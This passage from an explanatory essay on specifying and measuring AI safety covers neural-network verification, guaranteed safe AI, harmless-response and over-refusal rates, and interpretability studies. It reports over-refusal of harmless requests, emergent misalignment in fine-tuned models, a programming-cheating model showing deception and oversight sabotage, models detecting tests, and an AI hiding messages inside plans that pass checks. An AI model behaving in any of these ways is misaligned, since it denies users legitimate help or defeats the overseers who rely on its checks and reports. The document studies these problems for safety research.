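In each case, the neuron is linear, so choosing a case for every neuron turns the problem into a set of linear inequalities, which computers solve routinely. Trying every combination of cases always ends with the right answer for any network of this kind, so computer scientists call the problem decidable. But each neuron doubles the number of combinations, and 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

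Reluplex avoids most of these. It starts by guessing all the values in the network, allows some of them to violate their neurons' rules temporarily, and repairs them one by one. It splits a neuron into cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often determined the behaviour of the rest.

No known method avoids the explosion in every case, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as a famous logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of many clauses, each listing three statements (or their negations), and asks whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one item in every clause true. A neuron can encode a clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

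1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. Add up these outputs for n clauses, and the total reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

### An agent in a loop

This kind of check covers a single pass through a network. ACAS Xu runs in a loop, since its advice turns the drone, which changes its next inputs. It also has a little memory, because its previous advice helps select the next network. To verify several steps together, engineers need to model how the aircraft move and chain copies of the network. At one decision per second, a minute of flight takes 60 copies, with 18,000 neurons in total. Overestimates also compound from step to step. If each step overstates the range of possible positions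 by 10%, the estimate after 50 steps is about 117 times too wide, and engineers can conclude almost nothing from it.

An agent that can write itself notes of unlimited length is even harder to verify. It can carry out any computation that a computer program can, and no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. Real computers have finite memory, so an answer exists in principle, but there are far too many possible states to search. Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by designing a system so that a proof is feasible, because they only have to verify the system they built.

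### The size of network that tools can check

Research groups compare their tools at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results of the 2025 contest. While preparing the contest, the organisers found that some inputs broke the specification on one computer but not on another, because different hardware can round numbers differently. They therefore scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance for such discrepancies and once with a small one. The two rankings differed only in the order of the tools in fifth and sixth place.

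It still affects what a proof means, because the mathematical network in the proof differs slightly from the program that runs on the aircraft. Katz and colleagues had a related problem because their algorithm also rounded its numbers. They measured the accumulated error and corrected for it, but don't claim this guarantees a correct answer.

Language models have at least a hundred thousand times as many weights as one ACAS Xu network and are still far too large to verify with current methods. Researchers may be able to shorten proofs by using knowledge of a network's mechanism, as a later section discusses. Even with unlimited computing power, though, they would still have to decide which property to prove.

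### When the input is text

The engineers could write the head-on rule because the network's inputs were distances, angles and speeds, the quantities people use to describe a near miss. To write the rule "does not help cause a death" for a language model, we would need an inequality over the numbers that encode a user's text.

We could try to copy the form of the aircraft rule by requiring that, for every text x in the set D of dangerous requests, the model's score for refusing be higher than its score for complying. But D is hard to define. A few inequalities can describe a box of distances and angles, but nobody has a formula for the texts whose answers would help to kill someone. The question "Which garden plants are poisonous?" can come from a worried parent or a poisoner. As with the phishing email in the previous section, the fact that decides whether the request is dangerous may not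 be in the text.

Another specification requires only that similar inputs get the same answer. A network is "locally robust" at an input if no change smaller than some distance δ alters its answer. Katz and colleagues tested this for ACAS Xu. At one input, they found that a change of up to 0.05 could alter the advice, and they proved that a change of up to 0.025 could not. This rule doesn't require a description of danger, but a network that gives the same bad advice everywhere satisfies it. Similar text inputs can also need different answers. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, and a model that treated them alike would be dangerous.

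We could also use a second network to determine which requests belong to D. A proof would then show that the model refuses every request that network flags, and any mistake in the second network would become part of the definition of safety.

Specialists call this the missing-specification problem, and it arises for images too. "How do you specify 'a car'?" asks Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, a lecture on how to write specifications for systems that learn. There is no formula for the patterns of pixels that show a car. Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recommends specifying the whole system instead. His example is an emergency brake that uses a neural network to spot obstacles. The specification is

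G (dist(vehicle, obstacle) > Δ),

where G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. It doesn't mention the network's inputs or outputs, so nobody has to define a car in pixels. It also separates the mistakes that matter from the ones that don't. When Seshia and his collaborators tested the brake, they found some images that the network misclassified without any danger to the vehicle, and others where the mistake was a real hazard.

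Seshia classifies specifications in four ways, which help to show what is difficult about the rule on deaths.

- Level. A component-level specification is about the network alone, like the head-on rule. A system-level specification is about the network together with its surroundings, like the braking rule.
- Runs. A trace property can be checked on one run of the system at a time. A hyperproperty compares runs. For example, a bank might require its loan-rating network to rate two similar applicants similarly, and no single application could show a violation.
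- Scale. A Boolean specification is either met or broken, while a quantitative one gives a degree. A pole-balancing robot might score a point for every moment that the pole stays upright.
- Purpose. Specifications can be for safety, robustness, fairness and so on.

"Does not help cause a death" is a system-level rule, because the death happens outside the network. We can check from one run whether somebody died, but to find out whether the model's answer helped cause the death, we have to compare that run with what would have happened if the model had answered differently. The rule is therefore not a trace property, and because the second run never took place, we need a model of the world to predict it.

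### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to build such models. Their group of 17 includes Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex, and Seshia. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, and compare the current state of AI with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

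Guaranteed safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification within the world model.

For example, a warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop. In the world model, people in the warehouse move at up to 2 metres per second, in any direction, and the robot's sensor misses an approaching person at most once in a million approaches. The specification is that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving. If the robot starts to brake whenever someone comes within 2 metres, the gap can shrink by at most 3 metres per second for half a second, or 1.5 metres, so the robot stops with at least half a metre to spare. The robot can violate the specification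 only if the sensor fails, so the probability of a violation is at most one in a million per approach.

In general, if π is the AI system, φ is the specification and M is the set of world models under consideration, the guarantee has the form

P(π violates φ, according to m) ≤ δ for every m in M.

Using a set of models lets engineers allow for things they can't predict. They don't need a theory of how warehouse workers decide where to walk, because the proof covers every path that stays under the speed limit. But the bound applies to the real warehouse only if a model in the set describes it. The proof does not cover a worker running at 5 metres per second, who could close the gap by 3 metres before the robot stopped.

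Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this kind of error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system satisfies the specification for n steps within the model, then it will do so in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A flawless proof over 1,000 steps supports only about 37% confidence if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. Somebody has to estimate ε from experience with the real system, because the proof can't provide it.

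The verifier can check each plan that the AI proposes before anyone carries it out, instead of inspecting the network's internals. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee then holds even if the AI remains uninterpretable. This avoids most of the steps from measurement to behaviour that the first section described. The connecting premise is now that the world model covers everything relevant that could happen, and that the specification captures what people mean by safe.

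Internals matter again if the specification mentions them. Dalrymple and colleagues consider how to ensure that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. They suggest that developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network, and nobody has one for a black-box model.

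### Defining harm

An appendix to the same paper sketches a formal definition of harm, which relies on causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine how each depends on others. To find out what would have happened if X had been different, we set X to the other value and recalculate everything downstream of it. The definition adds a utility u between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility d, which represents what is normal in the situation. An event X = x that leads to outcome o causes harm if there is an alternative x′, leading to outcome o′, such that

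u(o) < d,

u(o) < u(o′),

and X being x rather than x′ caused the outcome to be o rather than o′.

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine and the child becomes ill, an outcome with a utility of 0.3. With the right dose, the child would have recovered, an outcome with a utility of 0.9. If the default utility is 0.8, the chatbot's answer caused harm, and most people would agree.

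Suppose the chatbot recommends a mediocre treatment that raises a patient's utility from 0.5 to 0.6, when the best treatment would have raised it to 0.9. The chatbot has done no harm if the default is her utility without treatment, 0.5, but it has done harm if the default is the normal standard of care, say 0.8. Someone has to choose the default utility for every situation, and that choice contains the moral judgement that the definition was supposed to make precise.

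The choice of alternatives also matters. A very capable AI's possible outputs might include a cure for a disease that nobody else can treat. If the default is good health, giving a sick person any answer other than the cure counts as harm.

Backup causes are another difficulty. If a poisoner gets instructions from a chatbot but would have found them in a library had it refused, the victim would have died either way. On the simple test of what would otherwise have happened, the chatbot's answer didn't cause the death, so it caused no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the full definition of causation is more complicated than this test. More elaborate theories can deal with backup causes, but they call their definition of harm a starting point and say that using it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly", a challenge.

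Their other suggestions mostly avoid the need for a general definition of harm. Developers can use a conservative specification that is stricter than safety requires, such as one that gives an AI no incentive to influence the outside world. They can also write a separate specification for each use, such as a limit on how toxic a newly designed molecule may be. A general definition of harm is most necessary for general-purpose assistants, but it is also hardest to write for them.

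### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is one of the most substantial critiques of this programme. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original paper, answers Dickson and other critics.

Dickson's main objection is that the proofs apply to simplified models, not to the world. His example is NASA's Perseverance Mars lander, whose software was guaranteed only to run as designed. The guarantee didn't cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the hardware. He adds that even a correct model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions.

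The reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if no one knows the exact temperature or has complete data on the starting conditions. Engineers can also install a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and switches to a cautious backup when they diverge.

This is a good answer where a few simple limits are enough, as with the warehouse robot. But someone still has to show that the limits are true, and a monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch before the damage is done. A robot can stop when a worker starts to run, but switching to a cautious backup is too late once an AI system has emailed a trade secret to a competitor. The reply also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers simulated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra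 springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified limit on its error, which a safety guarantee would need.

Dickson also objects that supporters promise failure rates of 0% when they should offer rough estimates. The reply is that guarantees can fall between these extremes, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. The original paper's definition allows this, so Dickson's objection is too strong. The definition also allows a weaker kind of guarantee, in which an estimate is certain to approach the true risk if the computation runs long enough. Such an estimate could still be badly wrong when someone has to decide whether to switch the system on.

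Dickson expects guarantees, if they are possible at all, to cover only short periods. The reply accepts that this may be so and describes a design that would make short guarantees useful. A powerful AI controls the system, and a simpler backup controller stands ready. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a state from which the backup could recover. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. This design requires a backup that people already trust and states from which recovery is possible, both of which are more common in a power grid than in a conversation.

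Another of his objections is that it is hard to know whether a physical machine matches the one in the proof, since it could have a faulty transistor or a secret backdoor. The reply proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These protect better against a swapped machine than against a defective one, because a signature can't reveal a manufacturing fault that nobody has noticed.

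Dickson doubts that the approach would reduce the most serious risks. He argues that we shouldn't expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines or chatbots proven never to misinform, and that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are even harder to address. The reply concedes the point about chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. It recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It also requires that the AI be unable to discover and exploit new physical principles, since the world model would not include them.

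The reply defends the original claim about DNA. Dickson's essay argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole body at the molecular level. The reply argues that guaranteeing that a virus can't infect people only requires checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This test would err on the side of safety by rejecting some useful gene therapies, and the reply acknowledges that it is beyond current capabilities. The test also treats "cannot infect a person" as the safety property. Some toxins damage cells by making holes in their membranes from outside, so DNA could meet the specification and still encode something lethal.

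Finally, Dickson argues that AI will help too late. He agrees that it will probably speed up the proofs, but thinks the hardest work is writing the models and specifications. By the time an AI can do that, it may be as dangerous as the systems it was supposed to make safe. The reply describes narrower AI assistants that would suggest parts of a model and look for surprising consequences of a draft specification, while human experts check the result. The assistants' usefulness would depend on whether the experts could recognise a bad specification from its consequences. They probably could for a collision rule, but for a specification of harm they might disagree about whether a consequence was bad.

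Other critics worry that an AI could hide a dangerous message inside a plan that passes every check. A suggested defence is to require a proof that the accepted solution is the only one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would carry one bit of information. With 1,000 acceptable solutions, its choice could carry about ten bits, which is still very little. This defence doesn't require defining harm or knowing the AI's motives, but few practical problems have a single correct answer.

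### What exists so far

The clearest successes that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes involve conventional software. Programmers have written a complete formal proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, and a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that formal methods could eliminate exploitable bugs. Both took a great deal of expert labour. The reply predicts that AI will reduce this labour, and reports that the success rate of AI systems on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% within a year. This evidence concerns proofs, which Dickson already expected to get easier. For world models, the reply cites WorldCoder, an AI agent that builds them by writing code.

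None of these is a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system, and the Singapore Consensus still described such guarantees as impractical for the most advanced systems in August 2026. Code suits this approach better because it often comes with a specification. Among other applications, Dalrymple and colleagues propose having a language model translate a program from C, a language prone to security bugs, into Rust. The verifier would have to show that the new program does the same thing as the old one and is free of certain kinds of security flaw. Nobody would need to understand the language model's weights or define harm, although a faithful translation of a harmful program would also pass.

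## Helpfulness and harmlessness as test scores

Harmful requests are hard to define with a formula, but people can often recognise them, so developers work from examples. They collect harmful and harmless requests, run a model on all of them, and have people or another model mark the answers. The model is considered safer the fewer harmful answers it gives to the harmful requests, and more useful the more it helps with the harmless ones. This is the most common definition in practice, and anyone who has the requests and the marking rules can apply it.

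### From three adjectives to two rates

The approach owes much to early work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because the three words are easy to remember. The paper calls them "subtle and ambiguous" and accepts that they conflict when a user wants help with something harmful. Being helpful can also mean suggesting another approach instead of just doing as asked, for example if someone wants to build a website in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. The researchers scored models by giving them pairs of responses and counting how often each model chose the better one, so whoever decided which response was better also decided what the three words meant.

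*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) "pragmatically defined" an aligned assistant by the same three words, helpful, honest and harmless. It also raises the concern that training with human feedback aligns models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that might appear in subtler contexts.

Developers now publish the scores in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. The main safety figure in Anthropic's cards is the harmless response rate, the share of rule-breaking requests that the model answers harmlessly. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%, and a review of its card, *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, calls the test saturated and treats over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests,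 as the real test. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Most of these refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, where harmless and harmful requests look most alike. An Anthropic card from early 2026 lists "higher-difficulty" sets of requests alongside the standard ones.

A score of this kind depends on the choice of requests. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84% for that model. It also lists changes to the test since earlier cards, including a new category for illegal and controlled substances and the split of one category into self-harm and disordered eating. If the overall score is the average across categories, a model that scores 100% in nine categories and 90% in a tenth gets 99%. If the tester then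 splits the tenth category in two and the model scores 90% on both halves, the overall score falls to 98.2%, although the model's answers have not changed.

The score also depends on the software around the network. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation, than when developers connected to it without them. The model may also behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two newest Claude models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

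### The price of a harmful answer

Two rates rank one model above another only if it does better on both, and often neither model does. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards the company uses in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious ones least often.

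Suppose model A answers 95% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones, while model B answers 80% and 2%. To compare them, let r be the number of harmless requests for each harmful one, and let c be the cost of one harmful answer, measured in useful answers. If a refusal is worth nothing either way, the value of each model per harmful request is

A: 0.95r − 0.10c

B: 0.80r − 0.02c.

A is better if 0.15r is greater than 0.08c, which means

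c < 1.875r.

With equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, A is better only if a harmful answer is less than 1.875 times as bad as a useful answer is good. With 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, the threshold is 1,875. If a harmful answer is 500 times as bad as a useful answer is good, B is better in the first case and A in the second. Even if we knew every weight in both networks, we would not know which to prefer, because r depends on who uses the model and c is a judgement about harm.

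Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the rate of harmful answers fell by 1.02 percentage points and the rate of over-refusal rose by 0.10. By the formula, the older model is better only if c is less than about 0.098r, or 98 useful answers when r is 1,000. Many people would set c well above 98 for a serious harmful answer. The calculation assumes that both cards used the same test, which they may not have. The harmless requests also all came from sensitive topics, so r here counts only requests of that kind.

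A single value of c is a simplification, because some harmful answers are much worse than others. One model might answer ten of a hundred harmful requests, all about buying illegal fireworks, while another answers only one, about making a nerve agent. Few people would call the second model safer, even though its harmless response rate is higher.

Anthropic sells two versions of a model that make this tradeoff differently. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Anthropic released the first pair, it said that it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (Anthropic,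 *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" because the model was more capable at cyberattacks, and accepted that its filters would still block some harmless uses.

This choice measurably affects usefulness. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the 5.1 models, cites a footnote in Anthropic's results. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because Fable's safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. The two models have identical weights, so nothing inside the network could explain the gap.

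According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, users get more help with no loss of safety. We can't tell this from the number of blocks alone, because a filter that let more harmful requests through would also block fewer requests.

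### Safety scores and general ability

A model might also score well on a safety test simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely safety scores follow general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score, using a weighted sum with the weights chosen to separate the models as much as possible. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and 0% means that they are unrelated.

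Two popular tests of alignment with human preferences correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model marks answers to 80 questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same. The two tests correlated with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlated with each other, which was 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety, and they propose defining AI safety research by goals that are empirically separable from capability.

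That proposal works better as a rule for research funding than as a definition of safety. A model that gets medicine doses right more often is more capable and also safer for patients. If a safety score correlates with capability, ordinary progress might have raised it anyway, but the score may still measure safety. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

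The models in the study are now outdated. They also ranged from one with half a billion weights to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and such a wide range tends to strengthen correlations. Height, for example, predicts reading ability very well in a group that includes both toddlers and adults. The link might be weaker among models of similar strength.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* later reported near-zero correlations between some safety benchmarks, which bears indirectly on the finding. If two benchmarks each have a correlation r with capability across the same models, their correlation with each other is at least 2r² − 1. At MT-Bench's 78.7%, that minimum is about 24%. Two uncorrelated safety benchmarks therefore can't both correlate with capability as strongly as MT-Bench did. Some safety benchmarks may actually measure capability, but it's unlikely that all of them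 do.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside a network

If a model refuses most harmful requests, something in its activations must distinguish them from most harmless ones. It could be a representation of harmfulness or merely a signal to refuse. The two are hard to tell apart in a well-behaved model because it refuses nearly all harmful requests and few others. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

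They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. A chat model receives the user's text followed by a few fixed markers that show where its reply should begin. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the user's text and again after the last marker. In each place, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused and for harmless ones that it had answered. They then scored a new request by

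s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless),

where h is the request's activations, the two μs are the averages, and cos measures how closely two directions match, from −1 to 1. If the match is 0.7 with the harmful average and 0.5 with the harmless one, s is 0.2, so the request falls in the harmful group.

At the end of the user's text, requests that the model wrongly answered or refused were mostly grouped by content, so harmful requests that it answered were still grouped with other harmful requests. After the last marker, they were grouped by the model's response, so harmless requests that it refused were grouped with other refused requests.

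Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these patterns affect the models' output. They took the difference between the two averages at each place and added it to the activations for harmless requests, a method called steering. In Llama 3, steering with the harmfulness pattern made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal pattern made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness pattern was much less effective in the other two models.

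Since both patterns can produce refusals, Zhao and colleagues ran a further test to separate them. They described a harmless request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, telling the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A "No" here looks like a refusal but means that the request is harmless. Steering with the harmfulness pattern moved the model towards "Certainly", while steering with the refusal pattern generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two patterns have different functions, and that the harmfulness pattern influences the model's judgement of harm.

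The study counts a request as harmful if it comes from AdvBench, JailbreakBench or Sorry-Bench, which are public collections. Harmless requests come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and from XSTest, which includes innocent questions deliberately written with alarming words. One example is how to "strangle options" to make money, which is a question about trading. A response counts as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", even if it then gives full instructions.

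The harmfulness pattern that researchers find depends on the list they use. Zhao and colleagues calculated a separate pattern for each category of harm in another collection, and the patterns differed considerably. In Qwen2, the harmfulness pattern for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, while the average for the corresponding refusal patterns was 0.89. A single harmfulness pattern is therefore partly an average over the harms in the list, and a list with more fraud and less violence would give a somewhat different one.

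Zhao and colleagues turned the score s into a filter, using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to detect unsafe requests. The table covers the requests that the chat model got wrong and gives the percentage of them that each method classified correctly.

| Chat model | Harmless but refused: internal score | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but answered: internal score | Harmful but answered: Llama Guard 3 |
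|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0 | 84.4 | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2 | 91.6 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 59.4 |

The internal score recognised over-refusals very well, but in Llama 3 and Qwen2 it missed more than 40% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, the ones a safety filter most needs to catch. Zhao and colleagues also report that it can fail on kinds of request that differ from its examples. They describe their result as an existence proof and leave open whether it holds for larger models.

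### The toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o, giving it a short round of further training, to write insecure code. It then began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This broader bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment, and researchers at OpenAI looked for its internal counterpart.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models fine-tuned on correct answers showed no such change.

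The study counts an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical actions. Expressing a wish for more power doesn't count by itself. GPT-4o marked the answers to 44 questions against a written rubric, and the researchers read a sample of the high-scoring answers to check that most were really misaligned. They replaced answers that were garbled, off-topic, refusals or absurd. One model's advice on keeping a neighbour off the lawn included cactuses and a bear trap, which counted as absurd and so didn't contribute to the misalignment score.

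Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most increased the misalignment score. Steering the misaligned models away from the same features reduced their misalignment scores.

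The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were active on sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant ones because they make bad advice more likely. Those characters also do other bad things, which would explain why the effect spreads.

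Two papers support parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A feature found by comparison with misaligned models might only describe the effects of misalignment. To address this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona pattern before any misaligned model exists and compares its effects with those of random patterns of the same size.

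Among the models examined in the OpenAI study, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. But Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature because steering with it raised the misalignment score, so some agreement between the feature and the score is unsurprising. The cases where the two disagreed are more informative. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model's misalignment score on the 44 questions was zero, but other tests showed increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

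### When the internal reading and the label disagree

A model fine-tuned on 5% bad data might be slightly misaligned in a way the test misses. If it gave a malicious answer once in 10,000 times, a tester who collected 100 answers to each of the 44 questions would still have a 64% chance of seeing none. Or the model might be harmless, with a feature that has become more active without affecting anything that matters. If "misaligned" means a positive score on the test, the feature is a false alarm. Wang and colleagues call it an early warning, which requires a definition of "misaligned" that goes beyond the test. The cheating model partly supports their reading, but only because researchers had other tests of bad behaviour to compare it with.

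Zhao and colleagues' filter raises a similar issue, since the labels on its examples can be wrong. Suppose an internal score agrees with people's labels on 95% of requests, and the labels are correct for 90%. The internal score could then be correct for anywhere between 85% and 95% of requests. It is correct for 95% if all the labels it disagrees with are wrong, and for 85% if they are all correct. The agreement rate is the same either way, so somebody has to look at the disputed requests and decide which are harmful, using a standard other than the labels or the internal score.

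Both studies connect their results to safety by assuming that the labels capture what people mean by "harmful" or "misaligned". The experiments test whether an internal pattern matches the labels and affects the model's output, but they don't test that assumption. They do this well, and the results can help developers find over-refusals or notice damage during training. But a pattern that matches a label perfectly is only as valid a measure of harm or misalignment as the label itself. It also can't reflect facts that the model never receives, such as the user's real intentions.

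Even a perfect reading of harmfulness would leave open when to refuse. Zhao and colleagues classify a request as harmful if s is above zero, and they note that zero may not be the right threshold. Suppose the probability that a request is harmful is p. Answering it gains one useful answer with probability 1 − p and costs c with probability p, so refusing is better if

p > 1 / (1 + c).

If one harmful answer cancels out the value of 9 useful ones, the model should refuse when p, the probability that its answer would be harmful, is above 10%. If it cancels out the value of 99, the threshold is 1%.

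The probability p depends in turn on the mix of requests. Suppose a certain internal score is 50 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, a request with that score is harmful with probability 50/51, or 98%, and the model should refuse it whether one harmful answer offsets 9 useful ones or 99. With 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, the probability is 50/1,050, or about 4.8%, so the model should answer if the number is 9 and refuse if it is 99. Researchers can estimate the factor of 50 from the network's activations, but they have to get the 1,000 from records of what people ask, and someone has to choose between 9 and 99.

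## Two mathematical accounts of internals: proofs of accuracy and singular learning theory

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to pick out the largest of four numbers, worked out from the weights how the networks did it, and used that knowledge to prove that they are usually right. People may disagree about whether a request is harmful, but correctness on this task has an exact definition, so the difficulty lies in the proof. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, gives researchers an exact quantity to measure in a network, but doesn't specify which values are safe.

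### A proof that a network finds the largest number

The networks are single-layer versions of the transformer, the design behind chatbots. Each receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, and on average they answer correctly 99.92% of the time.

Such a network divides its "attention" among the four numbers. Each number then raises or lowers the scores of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share. Gross and colleagues found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and that it mostly raises its own score. If the input is 41, 40, 40, 40, the 41 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, so the network still answers 41 even though 40 appears three times. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers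 are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

The theorem they wanted has the form

E[f(t)] ≥ b,

where t is a random input, f(t) is 1 if the network answers it correctly and 0 if not, and b is the accuracy they can prove. They point out that f can be any score with a formal specification. A safety score would fit too, if somebody wrote one down.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the input would multiply the number of cases by 64, and inputs of four numbers were the longest that Gross and colleagues could feasibly check this way.

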